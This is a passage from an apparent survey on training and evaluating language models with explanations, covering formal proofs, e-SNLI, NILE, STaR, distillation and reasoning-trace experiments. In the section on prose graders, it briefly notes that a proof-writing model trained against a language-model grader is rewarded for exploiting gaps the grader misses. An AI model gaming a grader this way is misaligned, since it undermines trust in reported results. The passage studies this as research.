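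Abzianidze proposes using proofs from LangPro, a program that reasons with logical forms close to ordinary English. LangPro proves a relation between two sentences by looking for a counterexample and failing to find one. For example, to prove that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly", it assumes that both are true and rules out the two possible cases. In the first, something hovers without flying, which is impossible. In the second, everything that hovers flies, so many birds fly and it cannot be true that few do.

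A program can grade another system's version of this proof by comparing it piece by piece with LangPro's. In the simplest form of the task, the system only has to state that hovering is a kind of flying and that "many" excludes "few". In the most detailed form, it has to produce the whole proof and name the rule used at each step. The proofs can use the original words of the sentences, so a reader does not need to know logical notation.

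Formal proofs would improve grading, but they cover much less than written explanations. Abzianidze estimates that LangPro could supply proofs for at least 20,000 of the more than one million items in existing datasets. That would be more than EntailmentBank's collection of up to 2,000 reasoning trees, which took about 20 minutes each to build by hand, but e-SNLI is far larger. The proposal leaves out neutral pairs, because there is no comparable proof that a hypothesis is left open. It also does not yet handle counting or comparisons.

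LangPro's answers also sometimes differ from the human labels. Abzianidze would have experts review these cases and often override the label. That makes sense if the aim is to teach logic, but SNLI's labels were meant to record what people would infer from a caption. A model trained on the corrected labels would learn a somewhat different task.

### Proof checkers and prose graders as sources of reward

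Mathematics, unlike photo captioning, already has an agreed standard for what counts as a proof, so both written explanations and formal proofs can provide a training signal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a system that learned through reinforcement learning to write formal proofs in Lean, a language whose checker either accepts or rejects each proof. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, for a score equivalent to a silver medal.

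AlphaProof needed many problems to practise on, and most mathematics is written in prose. According to Nature Asia (2025), its developers therefore translated 80 million statements into Lean automatically. Translation errors probably do less damage here than in Explanation-Refiner. A mistranslated problem is a different problem, but the checker can still check proofs of it correctly, so the system can still learn from it.

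*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a language model to grade proofs written in prose rather than in a formal language. The grader looks for mistakes in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. Because graders sometimes invent mistakes, a second check tests whether the reported ones are real. The model that writes the proofs gets more reward if it finds and fixes its own errors before submitting a proof. Training alternates between improving the grader and using it to improve the proof-writing model. For the hardest proofs, extra computation on grading replaces human labels.

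The proof checker is more trustworthy than the language model grader. The grader might miss a gap in a well-written proof, and training a writer against it rewards the writer for finding gaps that it misses. The second check addresses mistakes that the grader invents, not ones that it misses. But the grader can work with problems that nobody has translated into a formal language, and its criticism is readable. It could also in principle reward a proof for being clear, which a checker cannot measure.

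### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

By October 2026, AI systems were proving major research results, and mathematicians and computer scientists had to work out how to read the proofs. One example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on October 26.

The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. One has a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, and the statements are variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn). OpenAI's algorithm needs time of about

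2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI published a paper together with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Within two days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow accepted the result without checking the proof himself. He advised readers who wanted to understand it to start with O'Donnell's version.

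People quickly wrote simpler versions of the proof in OpenAI's paper, which suggests that a proof has to do more than establish that a result is true. But the case does not clearly favor prose over formal proofs, because the paper was also in prose and people still wanted something easier to read.

Someone still had to check that the statement proved in Lean was the one OpenAI meant to prove. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it was. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the main result only tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper does not mention this, although it is one of the first things a programmer would want to know about a new algorithm.

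Even an expert can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, but Fortnow had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He tells the story in response to complaints about the writing in 712 papers that OpenAI had released earlier that month, and points out that people's first drafts of proofs are often hard to read too.

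### Why the answer is right and why the model gave it

A proof can show that an answer is right without showing why a model gave it. Suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains a general word like "instrument". Its answer about the woman with the violin is right, and the prover Isabelle accepts the proof, but the proof is not a faithful account of the model's decision. Rewriting an explanation until a prover accepts it does not make it faithful, because the process does not involve checking how the model chose its label.

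A proof does faithfully explain an answer when the system derives the answer from the proof. LangPro answers "contradiction" because it has found a proof of contradiction. The stacking rule is also faithful if a program uses it to decide what to stack. But these systems reason in logic from the start, and attaching a proof to a language model's answer does not make the model reason that way.

Many decisions also have no agreed formal statement to prove. When a radiologist writes that a shadow on a scan is "worrisome for" pneumonia, the shadow does not entail pneumonia, because other conditions can cause it. The radiologist is reasoning from evidence to a likely cause, which is called abduction, and Abzianidze acknowledges that the proposed framework does not cover it. To get a valid proof, somebody would have to add the rule that such shadows always mean pneumonia. Isabelle would accept the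 proof even though the rule is false and leaves out the radiologist's doubt. One could instead express the claim as a probability, but clinicians would have to agree on the number and on which patients it applies to, and the checker could verify only the arithmetic.

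## Training on explanations written by people

An explanation can name the part of the input that makes an answer right, whereas a label contains only the answer. This matters when several features occur together in the training data. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" often appears alongside real contradictions.

Correct explanations are also harder to produce from shortcuts than correct labels. Camburu and colleagues tested networks that were given only the hypothesis, not the premise. These networks got 66 of 100 labels right, but their explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. A similar network that was given both got 80 labels right on the same items, and its explanations scored about 28. Removing the premise therefore cut the number of correct labels by about a sixth and the explanation score by about three quarters. Camburu and colleagues compared 66 with 6.83 and concluded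 that correct explanations were about ten times harder to produce from shortcuts. That estimate is too high, because explanations scored much lower than labels even when the network had the premise.

Whether learning to write explanations also improves a network's labels depends partly on how its design connects the two.

### Predicting first and explaining afterwards

Camburu and colleagues started from an existing network that turns each caption into a long list of numbers, u for the premise and v for the hypothesis. A classifier reads u, v, the differences |u − v| and the products u ⊙ v, and chooses a label. They added a second part, which reads the same numbers and writes an explanation that begins with the chosen label. Training minimised a joint loss:

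L = αL(label) + (1 − α)L(explanation)

The first loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the right label, and the second falls as it assigns more to the worker's words. α sets the balance between them. The explanation loss is much larger than the label loss because it is summed over words. On the test set it averaged about 2.4 per word, or about 28 for a 12-word explanation, whereas guessing evenly among three labels would give a label loss of 1.1. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy.

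The explanations made no clear difference to that accuracy. Over five runs, it averaged 84.01% without them and 83.96% with them, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. For the 80 items that the network labelled correctly, 34.68% of its explanations were correct.

Camburu and colleagues present this as a good result, since the network can justify its answers without losing accuracy. But it also counts against the idea that explanations help a network learn. The design may be partly responsible. The classifier never reads the explanation, so u and v can hold both the information for a shortcut and the information for an explanation.

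Training on explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on unfamiliar text, where shortcuts learned from SNLI should work less well. Camburu and colleagues tested the same networks on two other NLI datasets without further training. Accuracy was 53.27% without explanations and 53.54% with them on SICK-E, and 57% and 57.16% on MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of writing and speech. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. When the networks chose the right label, 30.64% of their explanations were correct on SICK-E but only 1.92% on MultiNLI, where most were nonsense or off-topic.

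Training with explanations also helped slightly on other tasks. Camburu and colleagues gave the network's lists of numbers to simple classifiers for ten other tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The explanations improved results significantly on four tasks and worsened them on one. A network trained to reproduce the captions instead of explaining them did significantly worse on six tasks and better on two, so the benefit cannot have come from practice in writing sentences.

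### Explaining first

Thinking of a reason before deciding seems more natural, so Camburu and colleagues trained one network to generate an explanation from the two captions and another to predict the label from the explanation alone. This is possible because a network can predict the correct label from e-SNLI's explanations 96.83% of the time.

| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
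| Labels only | 84.01% | none |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The explanations improved a lot, but not only because of the new order. Camburu and colleagues had chosen the first network's settings for label accuracy, but chose the later networks' settings for how well those networks predicted the workers' words. The best version also used attention, which gives the network access to individual words of the captions as it generates an explanation.

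One item pairs the premise that three firefighters come out of a subway station with the hypothesis that they put out a fire inside one. The correct label is neutral. The predict-then-explain network predicted contradiction and generated the nonsensical explanation that the firefighters cannot be "putting out a fire station" and putting out a fire at the same time. The network with attention generated the explanation that they "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station". This explanation led to the correct label and received full credit, although it only restates that the hypothesis might be false.

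Camburu and colleagues argue that a correct label from this system deserves more trust because the label comes from the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, doubt this. The first network learns to write explanations of the correct label, so it has to work out the label to write one. Explanations of each label also tend to have a typical form, such as "just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs, and the second network may only have to recognise the form. The first network would then make the real decision, for reasons that the explanation might not include. If so, the 96.83% figure measures how clearly the explanations give away the label, and is little evidence of how well they support it.

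### One explanation for each label

NILE, the system that Kumar and Talukdar propose instead, writes an explanation for every possible label before it chooses one. It uses three copies of the language model GPT-2, each trained on e-SNLI's explanations for one label, to write the explanations for that label. A second language model, RoBERTa, then scores each explanation alongside the captions, and the scores determine the answer. One version of NILE also uses bad explanations as evidence. For example, if the explanation for entailment is "A dog is a cat", the answer is probably contradiction.

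The form of an explanation could still provide a shortcut. If RoBERTa recognises the kind of sentence that people write for entailment, it can judge whether entailment is right from the captions alone, without using the explanation's content. Kumar and Talukdar therefore added training examples with explanations of the right form taken from different items, and trained RoBERTa to give these examples lower scores. They then swapped explanations in the same way at test time.

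The table shows label accuracy for the version of NILE that scores each explanation separately. The last column comes from SNLI's development set, where both versions of NILE scored over 91% with the proper explanations.

| System | SNLI | MultiNLI | SNLI with swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 91.5% | 79.3% | no effect possible |
| Explain, then predict | 86.2% | 56.1% | not tested |
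| NILE without the added examples | 90.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% |
| NILE with the added examples | 90.7% | 72.9% | 35.3% |

When NILE was trained with the added examples, swapping the explanations reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing, whereas without those examples its accuracy hardly depended on having the right explanations. The content of the explanation therefore clearly affects the answer in the version trained with them. But Kumar and Talukdar had trained that version to reject exactly this kind of mismatch, and they acknowledge that it may have learned other shortcuts.

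Making the label depend on an explanation lowered accuracy by less than one point on SNLI but by more than six on MultiNLI. This is the opposite of what one would expect if explanations taught a more general skill. The drop was probably larger on MultiNLI because the three models that wrote the explanations were trained only on photo captions. Their explanations for the chosen labels were correct for about 82 of 100 SNLI items but about 46 of 100 MultiNLI items, and a poor explanation can lead to a wrong label.

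### Answers and explanations from shared reasoning

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose a design in which the answer and the explanation do not depend on each other. The model first generates a short reasoning sequence and then receives the command "ANSWER" or "EXPLAIN". It handles the two commands separately, each time with access to the reasoning but not to its response to the other command.

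They tested this on decisions with known rules. In one task, the model must reproduce an invented procedure for approving mortgages. For one applicant, the reasoning is only "1,0,0,0,1". The explanation in words is that the loan is more than 79% of the property's value, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is at most 34 years old and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 40%, so the bank should issue the mortgage.

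A harder task used a randomly generated decision tree with seven levels and two possible answers. Five language models that learned it without the reasoning step gave answers that agreed with their own explanations between 43.5% and 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. With the reasoning step, agreement rose to at least 99.5%, and answer accuracy rose from around 50% to between 71.5% and 87.5%.

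The explanations, however, became less accurate. Without the reasoning step, at least 97.5% of them had given the right result, probably because they included every comparison in full. With it, they repeated any error in the reasoning. Losing some accuracy for faithfulness is reasonable, because the explanation for a wrong answer now shows the mistake that produced it. When Cahlik and colleagues flipped decisions in the reasoning at random, almost all of the changes carried over into both the answers and the explanations.

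A program generated these explanations from the rules, so the experiment does not show that human explanations would work as well. Nobody has a list of the intermediate decisions behind each e-SNLI label, and a worker's written explanation may leave out most of them.

### When an explanation adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a general account of why explanations so often fail to improve accuracy. They start from a standard description of learning as a search for the most probable parameters θ, given inputs X and labels Y:

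p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

An explanation can be part of Y in this formula, if the model learns to write it, or part of X, if the model reads it. It can also change the prior, p(θ), which is how plausible each possible model is before training. Hase and Bansal cite four studies that used free-form explanations as part of Y, including e-SNLI, and none of them improved accuracy on the task. They find it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its accuracy.

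They favour using explanations as input. However, an item's own explanation would reveal its label, and new items don't come with explanations. Their system therefore searches the training data for explanations of similar items and adds those to the input.

To find out when this works, they invented a task in which the model sees a sequence of 20 numbers and has to decide whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The first two numbers determine which pair to compare. For example, a sequence that begins with 962 and 1 might have the explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). This means that for any sequence beginning with 962, the model should compare the counts of 80 and 40 if the second number is 1, and the counts of 17 and 27 if it is 2. There are 500 different starting numbers, each with its own pairs and only ten training sequences.

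Models without explanations stayed below 65% accuracy. With retrieved explanations, accuracy rose above 98%. Using ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%.

Hase and Bansal derive six conditions from variations on this task. An explanation must make useful information easier to infer than it would be from the input alone. It must also be relevant to other items, and an easily computed feature must link it to them. In this task that feature was the starting number, and without it accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The model must be able to interpret the explanations. Finally, the classifier must reach a reasonable standard before the search system begins to learn, and vice versa, because each depends on the other's output.

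Explanations are hard to use for steering models away from shortcuts because the model has to interpret them. In one experiment, the explanation consisted only of the two numbers that mattered, such as 80 and 40. A person would take this as an instruction to compare them, but the model reached only about 75% accuracy. Answering yes whenever either pair passes the comparison gives the same score. The full explanation, with all four numbers, raised accuracy to over 99%, but only when the two comparisons were unrelated in the training data. When they always agreed, the full explanation did not help, presumably because comparing the wrong pair still gave the right label every time. Shortcuts in real data are hard to remove for the same reason.

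Hase and Bansal then tested their system on e-SNLI and on SemEval and TACRED, two datasets about how things mentioned in a sentence are related. With the full training sets, the system changed accuracy from 91.06% to 91.41% on e-SNLI, from 76.94% to 76.91% on SemEval and from 88.29% to 88.59% on TACRED. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the same was true with smaller training sets. Doubling the number of TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, produced a significant gain of about 1.3 points.

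They conclude that these datasets fail at least one of the six conditions, but they cannot say which. e-SNLI may well fail the first. One of its explanations is "Not all babies are blonde", which a language model has already learned and which is relevant to few other captions. The other two datasets may have had too few explanations (203 for SemEval and 169 for TACRED). A gain of about one point on e-SNLI is also within the margin of error.

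### Turning explanations into labelling rules

The TACRED explanations are more precise than most. One explanation for the label "spouse" is that "s husband" occurs between the two names, with no more than five words between them. A program can check this in any sentence. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes BabbleLabble, a system that turns such explanations into rules for labelling new text.

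In one task, people decided whether a news sentence implied that two people were married, and explained why. One sentence is about a woman who received a tax bill when her husband Gordon died, and the explanation is that "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name. A simple parser translates each explanation into many candidate rules. Filters then discard duplicates, rules that mislabel the original sentence, and rules that give every sentence the same label. For example, "right" in "right before" could also mean the right-hand side, but a rule based on that reading mislabels the original sentence.

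The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences, and a rule can skip sentences it does not apply to. Where rules conflict, a statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreement with the others and combines their labels. An ordinary classifier then learns from the resulting labels.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds.

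| Task | 30 explanations | 30 labels | Labels needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriages in news articles | 50.1 | 15.5 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.1 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Enzymes that act on proteins | 47.3 | 39.3 | 150 to 300 |

Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels, so explanations did save time. Training on labels still gave better results once there were enough of them, because the rules make mistakes. With 10,000 labels, the score for marriages was 55.0.

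The parser did not have to be very good. When Hancock and colleagues simulated a perfect one by hand, the average score rose by only 0.2 points. People's explanations were often poor general rules. One person explained a label by pointing to the word "husband" right before the first name. This rule was accurate only 13.6% of the time, but Hancock and colleagues raised its accuracy to 66.2% by changing it to refer to the second name. The final classifier scored 4.3 points higher on average than the combined rules, partly because it learned useful phrases that nobody had mentioned, such as "could produce a".

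Hase and Bansal classify this method as using explanations as a prior. It worked with explanations much like those that made no clear difference on TACRED. One likely reason for the difference is that BabbleLabble had almost no labels to learn from and used a simple classifier, whereas Hase and Bansal gave a pretrained language model at least 5,000 labelled examples. BabbleLabble also applied each explanation to every unlabelled sentence, and the marriage task had 22,195 of these. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) mentions another parser-based system in which one explanation improved results about as much as 13 to 30 labelled examples.

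BabbleLabble could not use most e-SNLI explanations. Its parser handles statements about words, positions and counts, and "Holds a stick implies using hands" contains nothing like that for it to check. For the disease task, someone had translated the explanations into English from existing program code. Prose served in BabbleLabble mainly as a convenient way to write formal rules, which suits experts who cannot program.

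### Explanations in prompts

Explained examples can also go in a model's prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (August 2026) compared six-example prompts with and without explanations on four language models. On the common-sense questions of ECQA, average accuracy was 79.1% with the examples alone and 77.3% with human explanations added. On e-SNLI, it was 72.4% without explanations and 72.6% with them. Both differences are within the variation between runs. The examples themselves helped on e-SNLI, where accuracy was 59.3% without them.

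The explanations did affect the models' answers. Dhaini and colleagues also paired each example with another example's explanation. On e-SNLI, this made accuracy 10.6 points lower than with matching explanations, but on ECQA it made almost no difference. A wrong explanation in an e-SNLI prompt therefore seems to lower accuracy more than a right one raises it. All four models date from 2024, and stronger models may respond differently.

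Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, had more success with one model. The task was to sort Reddit posts about opioids into six categories, such as misuse, addiction and recovery. The prompt contained 13 posts, each followed by its label and an explanation, a format that Yang credits to Lampinen and colleagues (2022). The explanations were passages that annotators had highlighted in the posts, so they were not free-form. On posts labelled by experts, the explanations raised GPT-4's accuracy from 55.4% to 63.2% but lowered GPT-3's from 62.2% to 61.1%.

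### When human explanations help

Human explanations are most useful when they contain information that the model lacks and can apply to many items. BabbleLabble's classifier started with almost no knowledge of its tasks, so even crude rules helped. A current language model does not need to learn from e-SNLI that a violin is an instrument, but it may still need to learn the conventions of a particular task. In Yang's study, for example, a post about a friend's addiction belongs in the category "Not Using", because the categories describe only the person who wrote the post. GPT-4 had particular trouble with this category, and general knowledge about opioids would not be enough to classify such a post correctly.

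Explanations can also help if people supply them for the test items, but this result is much less useful. Yang fine-tuned the language model T5-11B on posts with highlighted passages. With human highlights at test time, its accuracy on the expert-labelled posts was 76.6%, compared with 71.4% for a version that never used highlights. With highlights chosen by a model, it was 70.3%, barely better than the 69.6% for random sentences. A smaller model, DeBERTa, still improved somewhat with model-chosen highlights, scoring 70.3% with them and 67.6% without. But T5-11B had chosen those highlights, so the gain may have come from the larger model.

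*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) reports a similar dependence on written explanations. Models fine-tuned with explanations in their input did worse than ordinary models when the explanations were missing at test time. If a person has to write an explanation for every new item, they could simply label the item instead.

The benefit of human explanations also depends on the training method. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) reports clear gains when the language model's own parameters stayed fixed, but small and unstable gains when training adjusted all of them, which is the more common practice. Even the clear gains may not have come from the model using the reasons in the explanations. With the parameters fixed, corrupted explanations did about as well as the real ones after an automatic search for helpful replacement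 words.

Training on human explanations works when the aim is for a model to write explanations rather than to label more accurately. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) describes models trained on human explanations to produce both a label and an explanation, then tested on datasets they had not seen. Training on a small number of examples worked about as well as training on the full set, so there is little reason to collect another half a million explanations for this purpose. The choice of dataset made a large difference, and the choice of examples within it made a smaller one.

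## Training on explanations written by models

Language models can write explanations much faster than people, which makes it practical to explain every item in a training set. Researchers can then use the explanations to train a smaller model (distillation) or the model that wrote them (self-training). Both methods often raise accuracy, but it is less clear that the models learn from the reasons in the explanations.

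### Distillation

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher and the much smaller T5 as the student. They showed PaLM about ten examples, each with a question, an explanation and an answer. PaLM then wrote an explanation and an answer for each new question. For example, one question is how much more carpet Jesse needs for a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide if she already has 16 square feet. The explanation is that the room's area is its length times its width, or 11 × 15 square feet, and the answer is (11 × 15) − 16.

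The student practises two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing the explanation, and a marker at the start of the input shows which one to do. Training minimises

L = L(label) + λL(explanation)

where λ sets the weight of the explanations. This is close to the joint loss that Camburu and colleagues used for e-SNLI. The finished student can answer without writing an explanation, so it costs no more to run than a model trained on labels.

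The table shows accuracy for a T5 with 220 million parameters. ANLI is a harder NLI dataset, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about common sense, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Explanation and label as one text | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |
| Separate tasks, 20-billion-parameter teacher | 89.12% | 48.15% | 63.25% | 63.00% |
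| Separate tasks, PaLM as teacher | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |

The gain on e-SNLI is only about one point, but explanations also reduced the amount of data the student needed. A student trained on an eighth of e-SNLI with PaLM's explanations did better than one trained on all the labels without explanations. Human explanations made no clear difference for Camburu and colleagues, but their network was older and much weaker. Testing whether PaLM's explanations are better for training than people's would require training the same student on both.

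### Self-training

A model can also learn from its own explanations if there is some way to choose the good ones. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, chose them by checking the answers. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions that had correct answers but no explanations. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and then writes an explanation and an answer for each question.
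2. A program keeps the explanations that led to correct answers.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write an explanation that leads there. The program keeps the successful explanations but deletes the hints, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The original GPT-J trains on all the explanations that the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

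Without the third step, this is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, such training changes the parameters in the direction

Σ E[1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

Here x is a question, y is its correct answer, and r and ŷ are the model's explanation and answer. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so attempts with wrong answers add nothing to the sum.

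On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy when trained on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR without hints, and 72.5% with hints. A version of GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters, trained on answers alone, reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 10.7%.

Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowd workers rank explanations of correct answers. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above those GPT-J wrote before training than the reverse, and 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to the human explanations in CoS-E. The second result is less impressive because some of the human explanations are poor. One version of CoS-E gives "Rivers flow trough valleys" as an explanation more than 400 times.

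### Correct answers with bad reasoning

One CommonsenseQA question asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree". This explanation passes STaR's filter because the answer is correct.

With five choices, a random guess passes a fifth of the time, and simple word associations can raise this to about 30%. In NLI, which has three labels, a random guess would pass about a third of the time. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is particularly bad for yes-or-no questions and say nobody yet knows how to filter out bad reasoning there.

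They also tried to get more training data by sampling more varied attempts at each question. More of these attempts reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition problems, the models' written working became meaningless.

A model's reasoning can even get worse as its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's reasoning steps on medical questions before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps of uncertain correctness. Filtering out responses with wrong answers would not have caught these errors, because all the answers were correct.

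Other training methods can reduce the problem. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that gives more weight to the kinds of reasoning the student can do reliably. The method cut the share of traces with a correct answer but flawed reasoning from 26% to 11% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 20% to 7% on MATH, another mathematics set. A language model judged the reasoning, so these figures are probably less reliable than the accuracy figures.

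### Explanations written to fit a known answer

When STaR gives the model a hint, the model has to justify an answer it has already seen, much as the workers did for e-SNLI. This helped on CommonsenseQA, but *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in mathematics and programming, student models did much worse when trained on explanations written with the answer in view than on ones written without it. Both sets of explanations came from the same model, covered the same problems, had the same length and passed the same check. The harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer, not just from seeing it.

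One plausible reason is that a model that already has the answer can write an explanation without working the answer out. A student model trained to imitate such explanations learns to state conclusions confidently without learning how to reach them.

The amount of such text in the training data probably matters too. STaR's final CommonsenseQA model was trained on explanations written from hints for 8.5% of the training questions and on ordinary attempts for 78.2%. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), performance improved when explanations or corrections written from the answer replaced only the failed attempts, but fell when the model wrote every explanation from the answer.

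### Whether the words have to be in order

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested which features of an explanation a student model needs. The language model Mistral-7B wrote explanations for three sets of multiple-choice questions, and three small student models learned from them. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The explanation is that bodybuilders are typically stronger, which could help them throw faster.

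Wadhwa and colleagues put the explanation either before or after the answer in the training text. They also shuffled the explanation's words, or kept only the 15 word pieces that most influenced the answer of a model trained to explain first. The table shows average accuracy across the three student models. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and QuaRel covers comparisons of physical quantities such as speed.

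| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key word pieces | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |

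Explanations helped student models most when they came after the answer, too late to serve as reasoning. Shuffling their words made almost no difference there, but it sharply lowered accuracy when the explanation came before the answer. On QuaRel, where each question has two choices, it fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the students must often have failed to give a usable answer.

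The choice of words still mattered. Adding words that were only similar in meaning to the answer gave no clear benefit. On QuaRel, words that people had picked as important helped less than the automatically chosen ones, giving an average accuracy of 73.4%.

An explanation placed after the answer therefore works much like a list of relevant words. The grammar connecting them seems to add very little to this kind of training.

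### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Shuffled explanations still contain words about the right question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on problems paired with reasoning traces from different problems. They used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid because a program can check every step of a search for a path.

The traces came from a standard search algorithm called A*. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always chooses the one with the lowest value of

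f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records when the algorithm adds each cell to the list and when it explores it. A model with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, learned to write a trace and then a path. In the corrupted version, each maze had the trace of some other maze but its own correct path.

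The table shows the share of correct paths.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Longer corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same type | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
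| Randomly placed walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they usually matched or beat the models trained on correct traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from a different random starting point, the models trained on swapped traces still did better on mazes with randomly placed walls.

Each swapped trace was a real search of a different maze, so it could still teach a model how the grid works, and writing it gave the model extra computation before the answer. But following the trace's steps could not have helped the model search the maze it was asked to solve.

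In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Presumably a model can learn to rely on its traces or to ignore them, but has trouble when only some are relevant.

Further training that rewarded correct paths did not fix invalid traces. The model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on mazes of the same type, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

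The results are less striking for a model already trained on language. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 50,000 corridor mazes. On longer corridors, it found 78.2% of paths when trained without traces, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. In caves, the figures were 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1%. Correct traces were clearly better than swapped ones, and swapped traces were no better than none, though the researchers describe these results as consistent with their main findings.

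A more recent paper, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), supports a weaker version of the claim on a wider range of tasks. It compares training on correct and incorrect long reasoning traces, drawn from 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect samples. In mathematics, the incorrect traces produced most of the improvement that correct ones did. On tests of general reasoning, science and programming, both kinds gave nearly the same average results. But an incorrect trace can still contain many correct steps about the right problem, so using incorrect traces corrupts the training data much less than swapping does.

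### Lower accuracy with better calibration

The content of explanations can also do harm. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied rationale-augmented fine-tuning, in which a model learns to write an explanation and then the answer. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 18 tasks, using explanations from GPT-3.5 that had led to correct answers. Accuracy was lower on 11 of the tasks than after training on labels alone, but it was more than 40 percentage points higher on four sets of mathematics problems.

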